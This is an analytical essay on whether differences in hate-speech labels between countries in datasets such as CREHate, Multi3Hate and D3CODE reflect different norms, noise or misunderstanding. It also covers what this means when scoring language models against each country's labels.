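People in different countries can understand the same yes/no question differently. The Center for Media Engagement's *International Perspectives on What's Considered Hateful or Profane Online* examined how people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal define hateful speech and whether they distinguish it from profanity. The distinction was not clear to Dutch and Portuguese users. If a project asked Dutch annotators to identify hate speech without defining it, they might include posts that only contain swearing, and would then look stricter about hate than they are.

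Measurement invariance is the condition that a question and its answer scale work in the same way in every group compared. For graded ratings, researchers usually test it in three steps:

1. They check that the same posts go together in each country, so that people who object to one insult also tend to object to the same others.
2. They check that a given increase in a person's strictness raises the rating of each post by the same amount in each country.
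3. They check that equally strict people from different countries give each post the same average rating.

A comparison of country averages is safe only if the ratings pass all three.

A post that fails the third check shows differential item functioning, which means that annotators from different countries who are equally strict overall tend to label it differently. To test for this when labels are yes/no, an analyst can sort annotators by how many of the other posts they called hateful. The table shows the share of annotators who called each post hateful in an invented example with 100 annotators per country.

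| Annotators | Number in A | Number in B | Post 1, A | Post 1, B | Post 2, A | Post 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Strict | 50 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 59% | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Post 1 has a country gap of 18 points only because country A has more strict annotators. Equally strict people in the two countries answer it alike. Post 2 has no country gap, yet people in country B object to it more than equally strict people in country A do. A project that examined only country gaps would investigate Post 1 and miss Post 2.

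The test can't show why people answer Post 2 differently. The post might be a joke about religion, which people in B find less acceptable, or it might contain slang that people in A don't know. Analysts routinely use this method in educational testing, where a question that is harder for one of two equally able groups is often faulty, and test makers may drop it. A project on norms should not drop every post that fails the test, because it would lose the norm disagreements along with the faulty posts.

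Matching people by strictness also removes any difference that affects all posts equally. If people in B disapprove of rude speech in general, or just use the word "hate" more readily, the test will not detect either.

The result also depends on the other posts in the set. Suppose half of them are jokes about religion, which offend people in B more than people in A. B's annotators then look strict overall, so the analyst matches them with stricter people from A. Compared with those matches, B's annotators seem lenient about the remaining posts, even if the two populations view those posts identically. To avoid this, the analyst can match people only on posts where norms are unlikely to differ, such as blatant threats. But the analyst has to judge which posts those are, and can't use the ratings to confirm that judgment.

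The existing datasets have too few annotators per post for such tests. In D3CODE, three people from each region rated the same set of 35 comments. Bui and colleagues gave annotators in every country the same fixed batches of memes, so matching is possible in principle, but usually only about five people per country rated each batch.

### D3CODE's definition experiment

Davani and colleagues tested whether a common definition would reduce the differences between regions by showing half of the annotators a note defining "extremely offensive". The differences were smaller among these annotators (*F* = 15.22) than among the other half (*F* = 18.95), but they were still significant.

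An *F* value of about 1 is what chance alone would produce, so the excess over 1 reflects the differences between regions. If the two halves were equally large and equally noisy, the note reduced the variance between regions by about a fifth:

(18.95 − 15.22) / (18.95 − 1) = 21%

Because variance is a squared measure, the typical difference between two regions fell by only about 11%.

Even this small reduction may be due to chance. With eight regions, *F* values of this size have standard errors of roughly 3, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.4, more than the observed drop of 3.7. The true effect could be anything from a modest increase in the regional differences to a large reduction. Davani and colleagues also added the presence of the note to a model of all the ratings, and the regional effect hardly changed. However, that analysis only corrects for the note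 raising or lowering everyone's ratings by the same amount. They do not report testing whether the regional gaps were smaller among people who saw the note.

The experiment shows that regional differences remain significant when everyone reads the same definition. But the note defined only the top of the scale and didn't explain how to choose between 1, 2 and 3. It also relied on words such as "impolite" and "rude", which people interpret by local standards. An Egyptian and a Dutch annotator could both follow it carefully and still disagree about whether a comment is strongly impolite. A disagreement about norms would produce lasting differences, but so would response styles and unrepresentative samples, because changing the note wouldn't remove their effects. A stronger version of the experiment would give an example post for every point on the scale.

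### Reasons given by people who know both countries

To find out why American and Indian labels differed in Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who spoke both Hindi and English, were born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. These informants saw memes whose labels differed between the countries and explained the disagreement in their own words. One researcher condensed the explanations into 37 codes, a hired annotator independently assigned the codes again, and the team grouped the codes into six themes.

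| Themes | Share |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity around minority groups; social norms and cultural values | 53.6% |
| Historical and political context; stereotypes that don't exist in one country | 31% |
| Ambiguity | 10.3% |
| Language error | 5.2% |

Bui and colleagues count the first two rows, 84.6% in all, as reasons that likely reflect cultural differences. However, many of these reasons are not disagreements about norms. One informant explained that a meme used a stereotype about Asians that is unknown in India. Indians who don't recognise the stereotype understand the meme differently, which confounds a test of whether norms differ. Another informant explained that a meme mocked immigrants or people of colour from an American point of view, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. Americans and Indians could agree that mocking marginalised groups is wrong and still label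 this meme differently because they disagree about who is marginalised.

The clearest example of a norm concerns a meme about a father. According to the informant, an Indian father has the authority to discipline his children, so the caption insults him, whereas American parents have to follow society's code of conduct towards children. Even here, it is unclear whether insulting a father counts as hate speech under the definition that annotators received.

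The informants also knew that the labels differed and were asked to explain why. People can usually think of a cultural reason for any difference between two countries, even one that arose by chance. Randomly mixed panels disagreed often enough that chance may account for more than half of the disagreements between the United States and India. Ambiguity, the only theme that allows for such noise, covers just 10.3% of the reasons.

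The coding made cultural explanations even more likely. Every code is for some kind of cultural difference, from diet to gun laws, except one for ambiguity and one for translation errors. No code covers differences in education or age, although far more of the Indian annotators had a university degree. Bui and colleagues do not report how often the two coders agreed.

These explanations are still useful, because people who have lived in both countries can point out a missing stereotype or a family custom that a researcher might not think to test. To check how readily informants find cultural reasons, a project could include some memes on which two panels from the same country disagreed and present them as disagreements between countries. If informants give cultural explanations for most of those too, their explanations of the actual gaps between countries deserve little weight.

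### Reasons assigned by researchers

Lee and colleagues took a random sample of 400 from the 692 CREHate posts on which the five countries' labels differed, and two of the researchers assigned each post a likely cause. They did not ask anyone from the five countries to explain the disagreements. The causes came from an existing list of reasons why individual annotators disagree, which has four main categories: ambiguity, subjectivity, missing information and sloppy annotation. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% of the posts and subjectivity for 37.5%. The most common specific cause was sarcasm, a subtype of ambiguity, followed by personal bias.

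The two researchers' initial agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.556, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If they would have agreed on a fifth of the posts by chance, this means they agreed on about 64%. They settled their disagreements by discussion, which gives every post a single code but does not make the codes more likely to be correct.

The list has no category for norms, so the results can't show how common norm disagreements are. Some of them may have been labelled "personal bias". The researchers used that label for posts on divisive subjects such as politics, because they had no information about what the annotators thought. One example calls someone a supporter of terrorists for backing the Provisional IRA. Annotators in two countries might disagree about it because they have different standards for political insults, or because only some of them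 know the history.

Sarcasm also only partly explains a gap between countries. It can explain why people disagree about a British post that reads "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", but not why the majority in one country would take it as harmless and the majority in another as hateful. That difference could reflect different habits of humour, or it could be chance, because a sarcastic post may divide people evenly in every country, and panels of five would then often produce different majority labels.

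Lee and colleagues coded only disputed posts, so they cannot show that sarcasm makes disputes more likely. If 20% of both the disputed and the undisputed posts were sarcastic, sarcasm would not explain the disputes. Coders could test this by also coding a few hundred undisputed posts, without being told which posts were disputed.

The two studies reached very different conclusions partly because they started with different categories. Nearly all of Bui and colleagues' codes refer to culture, while Lee and colleagues' list describes features of posts and individual annotators. It would be better to ask the original annotators for a short reason right after each vote. Coders who don't know the annotators' countries could then sort the reasons into categories that cover both norms and misunderstandings.

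### Agreement by topic and cultural distance

Norm disagreements should be concentrated on subjects where standards differ, and between particular countries. Multi3Hate's results partly fit this prediction.

| Subject | Memes | Average agreement of two countries | United States and Germany | Pair with lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 61 | 78% | 83% | United States and India, 74% |
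| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | 81% | United States and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 44 | 75% | 77% | United States and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 95 | 69% | 72% | United States and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 19 | 61% | 73% | United States and China, 42% |

The American labels matched the German ones on about 14 of the 19 LGBTQ+ memes and the Chinese ones on about 8. If these memes were simply harder to judge, agreement should have fallen by a similar amount for every pair of countries. Bui and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this subject to deeper cultural sensitivities and differing norms.

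That is plausible, but 19 memes is a small sample, and 42% is the most extreme of 50 figures (ten pairs of countries on five subjects). All 19 are about transgender people and use three stock images, so a misunderstanding of one image could affect about a third of them. Translation may also matter more for this subject, because Hindi's gendered verbs can force a translator to present a transgender person as a man or a woman, which may add or remove an insult.

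In D3CODE, annotators from different regions also disagree more on comments that mention a social group. Davani and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the regions' majority votes on a comment averaged 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for the randomly selected comments, which were already likely to divide people.

One of these comments complains about transgender athletes and students and concludes, "This is what feminism gets you in society." Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, but majorities in the other four regions did not. People who gave the same label may hold opposite norms. Some people in the Arab region may have objected to the mention of transgender people, while some North Americans may have objected to the hostility towards them. Asking people what makes the comment offensive would separate these reactions.

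Lee and colleagues compared label agreement between countries in CREHate with an index of cultural distance based on national scores for traits such as individualism. Countries further apart on the index agreed less (*r* = −0.658, *p* = 0.039), as we would expect if they disagreed about norms. But all four pairs that include Singapore have distances above 2, and the other six are below 0.5, so the correlation mostly compares Singapore with the other countries. Singapore was also the only country whose annotators came from Tictag. Among the four pairs that include Singapore, the pair with South Africa has the smallest distance but agreed least.

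Such patterns are hard to interpret. Davani and colleagues found higher offensiveness ratings in countries that score high on individualism, but lower ratings in countries culturally similar to the United States, which is one of the most individualist countries. With only 21 countries and many national scores to choose from, an analyst can easily find some scores that fit the ratings.

### One disputed post, step by step

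The CREHate post "Out of all the immigrants how many are gonna go back home?" was labeled "hate" in Britain and "non-hate" in Singapore. A project could test whether this difference is a disagreement about norms by having 200 new annotators in each country rate the post among 30 others and then answer follow-up questions. The results below are invented and include 95% margins of error.

| Check | "Hate" in Britain and Singapore, or gap | What the result rules out |
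|---|---|---|
| 1. Count only the new votes | 68% and 36%, a gap of 32 ± 9 points | Chance in panels of five |
| 2. Keep only people who think the writer wants immigrants to leave | 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 ± 11 | Different readings as the whole explanation |
| 3. Weight both samples to the same mix of age and education | 19 ± 12 | Differences in those traits |
| 4. Compare people who are equally strict about the other posts | 17 ± 12 | General strictness and habits with the label |
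| 5. Ask whether most compatriots would say that nobody should post this | 72% and 41% answer yes | A purely personal reaction |

The checks come in this order because each depends on the ones before. Explaining a gap is pointless if the gap may not exist, and so is asking about norms if people have interpreted the post differently.

In the second check, annotators vote and then choose between several paraphrases of the post. Singaporeans who recognise the taunt may have lived in Britain, so the project should also show a one-line explanation of it to a random half of the annotators, as in a glossary experiment. If the post is translated, the project should also use a crossed design at this stage. If the gap disappears here, the project should record it as a difference in understanding.

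The third check covers only the traits the project recorded. If all the Singaporeans come from one platform and all the Britons from another, weighting can't remove the effect of the platforms, and the project needs a bridging sample.

If the gap disappears at the fourth check, one country's annotators judge the whole set more strictly, and the gap isn't specific to this post. That country may have stricter norms about rude speech, or its annotators may use "hate" more readily. If the gap remains but people in both countries give the same answers in the fifth check, the project has found a difference in personal reactions without evidence of different norms. Differences in moral values might help explain that difference.

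With these invented results, the project can record a norm disagreement of an estimated 17 points, although the true figure could be anywhere between about 5 and 29.

The right entry is "undetermined" if the project couldn't carry out one of the checks, if two checks conflict, or if the margin of error at any stage includes both zero and a gap large enough to matter. The last case will be common because the second check shrinks the sample. With 100 annotators per country instead of 200, the same percentages would leave a gap of 17 ± 17 points after the fourth check, so the project could not tell whether any gap remained. A project that tests many posts also needs stricter margins, because some will pass by chance.

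## Judging a model against each country's labels

To score a language model, researchers ask it to label posts that already have a majority label from each country. The model's accuracy for a country is the share of posts on which its label matches that country's. If its accuracy is higher for the United States than for Singapore, they usually conclude that the model judges by American standards. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a test of models that read memes, repeats this inference when it credits CREHate with revealing that language models align with American norms. But a model's accuracy can also be lower for a country because the labels there are less reliable, or because the annotators misunderstood the posts.

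### The scores behind the claim

Lee and colleagues gave five language models all 1,580 CREHate posts, along with the definition of hate speech that the annotators had read. They averaged the results over five wordings of the question and two orders of the answer options. The table shows the percentage of each country's majority labels that the models matched.

| Model | Britain | United States | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
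|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 66.3 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

Of the five models, only GPT-4 and OPT matched the American labels better than any other country's. The other three matched the British labels best, and Flan-T5 matched the American labels worst. GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate on Singapore's labels than on the American ones. The table is therefore evidence about GPT-4 more than about language models in general.

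The results from Multi3Hate look more uniform. Bui and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2 on memes in five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. The models matched the American labels best in 42 of these 50 settings. They matched the Indian labels worst in 30 settings and the Chinese labels worst in 19. With English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. The settings are not independent, because they all use the same 300 memes and the same five sets of labels. Anything odd about the American labels would therefore affect every setting.

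The American annotators called the fewest memes hateful. A program that always answered "non-hate" would match 49% of the American labels, 41% of the German, 40% of the Indian and 37% of the Chinese. When InternVL2 saw the Hindi memes without typed captions, it matched 48% of the American labels, 42% of the German, 43% of the Indian and 41% of the Chinese. It may simply have called very few memes hateful, yet this is one of the 42 settings that favour the United States.

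For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues compared each region's majority votes with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates comments for toxicity. The scores correlated most strongly with votes from Latin America and the Arab region, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. This pattern does not suggest a bias towards the English-speaking world. Davani and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers who label training data for such tools are often in the Global South. They also note that the tool's scores are generally fairly high, while annotators in Oceania and the Sinosphere seldom choose high ratings.

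A region that votes "offensive" less often can have a lower correlation with the tool's scores, even if the tool and all the regions rank the comments identically. If the scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with a region's yes/no votes can't exceed about 0.76 when 30% of comments get a majority for "offensive", or about 0.58 when only 10% do.

### What a six-point gap consists of

When two countries give a post the same label, a model matches both or neither. Any difference in accuracy comes from the posts on which their labels differ. If *D* is the share of such posts, and *w* is the share of them on which the model sides with the first country, then

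accuracy gap = *D*(2*w* − 1)

GPT-4 and GPT-4o both leaned towards the American labels but did not follow them consistently. GPT-4 matched the American labels on 95 more posts than it matched the Singaporean labels, a gap of 6.0 points. Judging by the agreement figures that Lee and colleagues give for other pairs of countries, the American and Singaporean labels differed on between 18% and 23% of posts. If so, GPT-4 matched the American label on about 63 to 67% of the disputed posts. GPT-4o matched the American label on about 69% of the 99 memes that American and Indian annotators labelled differently.

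Lee et al. and Bui et al. both report that many of their gaps are statistically significant. Their test compares a model's accuracy across different wordings of the prompt, so it shows that the gap does not depend on the wording, but not whether the gap would remain with a new set of posts or annotators.

The formula also gives a margin of error for new posts. With *n* posts, it is roughly

1.96 × √[(*D* − gap²)/*n*]

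For GPT-4 on CREHate, the margin is about two points, so the six-point gap is not due to which posts the dataset contains. With 300 memes, the margins are wider. GPT-4o's 12.7-point gap between the United States and India has a margin of about six points. Its 3.6-point gap between the United States and Germany has a margin of about five, so a different set of memes might well have put Germany first.

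### When one country's labels are noisier

Suppose two countries have the same norms, so every post has the same correct label in both. Each annotator gives the correct label 85% of the time in country A and 75% in country B, and the errors are independent. The majority label of a panel of five is correct if at least three annotators are correct. The table shows the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are correct.

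| Annotators who are right | Formula | Country A (*a* = 0.85) | Country B (*a* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | *a*⁵ | 44.37% | 23.73% |
| Four | 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) | 39.15% | 39.55% |
| Three | 10*a*³(1 − *a*)² | 13.82% | 26.37% |
| Majority is right | Sum | 97.34% | 89.65% |

A model that always gives the correct label would score 97.3% in country A and 89.6% in country B. The gap of nearly eight points would look like a bias towards country A, even though the two countries have identical norms.

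CREHate's annotators did differ in how much they agreed with compatriots. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.462 in the United States and 0.344 in Singapore. If half the posts are hateful and annotators are equally accurate on all of them, then

alpha = (2*a* − 1)²

so the accuracy of a single annotator is (1 + √alpha)/2, or 84% in the United States and 79% in Singapore. This is a smaller difference than in the example.

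We can use this to estimate how GPT-4 would score if noise were the only difference between the countries. The estimates below assume that GPT-4 gives the correct label equally often in every country, at the rate that reproduces its American score of 83%, and that its errors are unrelated to the annotators'.

| Country | Alpha | Majority label is right | GPT-4, expected | GPT-4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
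| United States | 0.462 | 96.8% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Britain | 0.425 | 96.0% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| Australia | 0.408 | 95.6% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 0.351 | 93.9% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Singapore | 0.344 | 93.7% | 78.6% | 74.7% |

Noise accounts for most of the difference between the United States and South Africa, but only about two points of the six-point gap between the United States and Singapore. South Africa's annotators agreed with each other almost as little as Singapore's, yet GPT-4 scored more than three points higher against the South African labels.

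The assumption of equal accuracy on all posts is too simple. It implies that two Singaporean panels would agree on 88% of posts and two American panels on 94%, but the randomly mixed panels agreed on only 81%. Some posts must divide annotators much more than others, and the majority labels on those posts are less stable. If opinion is spread smoothly across the posts, from nearly unanimous to evenly split, the expected gap between the United States and Singapore rises to about three points, half of the actual gap.

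Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, found another sign of noise in CREHate. Two Singaporean annotators agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American did. The invented example produces the same pattern. Two annotators from country B agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while one from each country agrees 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of the time. The pattern would be surprising if Singaporeans shared a distinct standard. The Singaporean annotators may have been guessing at unfamiliar posts or sincerely disagreeing with one another, rather than being careless.

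Lee and colleagues also trained seven small language models separately on each country's labels and tested them on held-out posts. Averaged over the seven, the F1 score was 66.3 for Singapore, 69.0 for the United States and between 69.8 and 70.7 for the other three. Singapore's labels were thus the hardest to predict even after training on them. This is weak evidence, because the test set had only about 237 posts, but it suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the labels. The lower score could also come from the models' earlier training, if that included little Singapore English.

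### Posts on which a country's annotators were unanimous

To address the objection about noise, Lee and colleagues scored the models again for each country, using only the posts that all five of that country's annotators had labeled the same way. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. They concluded that the bias is inherent in the model and not a result of annotation quality.

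This is a strong reply to an explanation based on independent noise. In the invented example, the chance that a unanimous panel is wrong is

(1 − *a*)⁵ / [*a*⁵ + (1 − *a*)⁵]

which is 0.02% in country A and 0.4% in country B. A perfect model's gap would therefore shrink from 7.7 points to 0.4. GPT-4's gap grew instead, from 6.0 points to 8.1.

The explanation still fails if some posts are harder than others. In an extreme case, some posts are obvious to everyone, including the model, and all the others are a coin toss. With CREHate's alphas, the model would then miss about 3% of the unanimous American labels and 5% of the Singaporean ones, a gap of only two points. The South African results also count against the explanation, since GPT-4 matched 92.8% of the country's unanimous labels despite the low agreement there.

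Keeping only unanimous posts rules out independent noise, but it does not establish that GPT-4 applies American norms, because annotators can share an error. If nobody on a Singaporean panel knows that *abbos* is a slur, all five may vote "non-hate", and the post is kept. The filter would also keep labels that reflect a habit common among users of Tictag, the platform that supplied all the Singaporeans.

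The comparison also uses different posts for each country. Suppose a model matches the unanimous label on 98% of plain posts and 70% of obscure ones, whichever country the label comes from. The shares of plain posts below are invented.

| | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posts among the unanimous ones | 90% | 60% |
| Obscure posts among the unanimous ones | 10% | 40% |
| Model's accuracy | 95.2% | 86.8% |

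The model treats the two countries alike, but its accuracy against their labels differs by more than eight points. This could happen if obscure American references divide American annotators, while Singaporean annotators miss them and all vote "non-hate".

On unanimous posts, GPT-3.5 did better for Singapore (85.1%) than for the United States (82.6%), so whatever lowers GPT-4's score for Singapore does not lower every model's. GPT-3.5 might miss the same references as the Singaporeans, which would help it match their labels. But a lack of knowledge doesn't always help, since OPT, the least accurate of the five models for Singapore, matched 81.0% of the American labels and only 75.0% of the Singaporean ones. GPT-4's lower score could also reflect a real difference in norms between the two countries, with GPT-4's judgments closer to the American ones.

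A better check would use only posts that were unanimous in both countries. If the two labels agree, the model's score is the same for both, so any gap must come from posts on which all five Americans voted one way and all five Singaporeans the other. Chance almost never produces these. If the two populations had the same opinions, and all 1,580 posts split both of them evenly, the expected number would be

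1,580 × 2 × (1/32) × (1/32) ≈ 3

Thirty such posts would be clear evidence that the two groups of annotators differ systematically. Researchers could read all 30, ask new annotators how they interpret each one, and check which group's labels the model's labels match.

### Naming the country in the prompt

Lee and colleagues added a country to their prompts, which might correct GPT-4's answers if it applies American standards by default. For example, they asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" or told the model to answer as a very typical person there. This changed only 6.5 to 8% of GPT-4's answers. When the prompt named Singapore, GPT-4's accuracy for Singapore went from 74.7% to 73.3%, and naming Britain, the United States or Australia instead gave nearly the same figure.

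Accuracy can stay almost the same when many answers change, because the changes can cancel out. If naming Singapore changed about 110 of the 1,580 answers, a fall of 1.4 points means about 44 moved towards the Singaporean labels and 66 moved away. GPT-4 did respond to the country's name, but its answers did not get closer to the panel's overall.

In Multi3Hate, when GPT-4o judged memes in each country's own language, adding the country's name to the prompt lowered its accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points in all five countries. Writing the prompt in German, Spanish, Hindi or Mandarin instead of English did not significantly change how well the model matched the labels from the country where that language is spoken.

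These results show that naming a country doesn't reliably make such a model reproduce that country's labels. They don't show that the model can only apply American norms. If Singaporeans and Americans have the same norms and the labels differ because of noise or unfamiliar slang, the model should not change its answers in response to the instruction. A model could also have learned how two countries' norms differ but fail to use that information because the prompt is so short.

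A test by Wang and colleagues provides some evidence for the last possibility. They gave models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, an annotator's profile and asked whether that annotator would find a post more or less offensive than people in general. Models given only the profile predicted no difference in the vast majority of cases. Those that first had to reason about how the post might strike such a person were better at identifying which groups tend to be stricter. The profiles combined country with other traits, so this is only a hint about what a better country prompt might achieve.

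Showing a model example labels may work better than describing the people who made them. Cai and Zafarani asked Llama 2, a small and now old model, to predict how individual CREHate annotators would label posts. It got 57.2% right with no information about the person, 56.8% with the person's background, and 61.5% with some of the person's earlier labels. A project could try the same with countries, by showing a model 50 posts with Singaporean labels and testing it on other posts. As a control, the project should also show the model the same 50 posts with American labels. If only the Singaporean examples raise accuracy for Singapore, the labels contain a pattern that the model can learn, though that pattern may reflect unfamiliar words rather than norms.

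### Whether newer models show the same gaps

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old by late 2026, and later tests on the same data do not settle whether the gaps remain in newer models. Cai and Zafarani tested GPT-5 on CREHate and found that it matched 71.1% of individual annotators' labels, with all five countries combined. This does not show a decline from GPT-4's scores, because one person's label is harder to predict than the majority label. CREHate's alphas imply that two annotators from the same country agree about 67% of the time in Singapore and 73% in the United States, so GPT-5 matches an annotator roughly as often as another person from that country would.

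Wang and colleagues average their main results over datasets and models, so they don't show how well any model matches a particular country either.

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a model to adapt to culture. The model separates cultural cues, such as idioms, tone and formality, from the rest of a text, checks whether its answer fits the culture it has inferred, and revises the answer if it does not. They report better results than earlier methods on several cross-cultural benchmarks. A smaller gap between countries after such training would be welcome if the labels reflect norms. But a model can also raise its score on Singaporean labels by learning which American slurs Singaporean annotators overlook.

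### What to publish beside a country score

An accuracy of 75% means little without knowing how high a perfect model could score. Agreement between two panels from the same country gives an estimate of this. In the invented country B, where a perfect model scores 89.6%, two panels agree on only 81.4% of posts, because both make mistakes. If *r* is the share of posts on which two panels agree, the score of a model that always gives the correct label is at most

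[1 + √(2*r* − 1)] / 2

With *r* = 0.814, this gives 89.6%. The ceiling is lower if some posts are harder than others. A model that scores 80% where the ceiling is 90% has more room to improve than one that scores 75% where the ceiling is 78%, even though its raw score is higher.

Each gap also needs an interval that accounts for the choice of both annotators and posts. The two-point margin for GPT-4 accounts only for the choice of posts. To include both, an analyst can repeatedly draw random samples of posts and of annotators with all their votes, then recompute the majority labels and the gap each time.

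The project should score the model on the same posts for all countries and report how often its answers match each country's labels when those labels differ. It should also report the accuracy of always answering "hate" and of always answering "non-hate", to show whether a gap between countries could come from how readily the model answers "hate" overall.

Separating the results by where the posts came from would help to identify the cause. On unanimous posts, GPT-4's gap between the United States and Singapore was 9.0 points for the mostly American SBIC posts and 6.4 for the local posts from Singapore, Britain, Australia and South Africa. This fits the idea that Singaporeans missed American references, but they may not have understood the British, Australian and South African posts either. Singapore's own posts would be a better test, because Singaporeans are more likely than Americans to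 understand them. If GPT-4 still matched the American labels better on those posts, Singaporeans' unfamiliarity with foreign slang could not be the reason. CREHate has only 150 posts from Singapore, which would leave a margin of error of seven or eight points on the gap, and it would take about 1,000 to reduce that to three.
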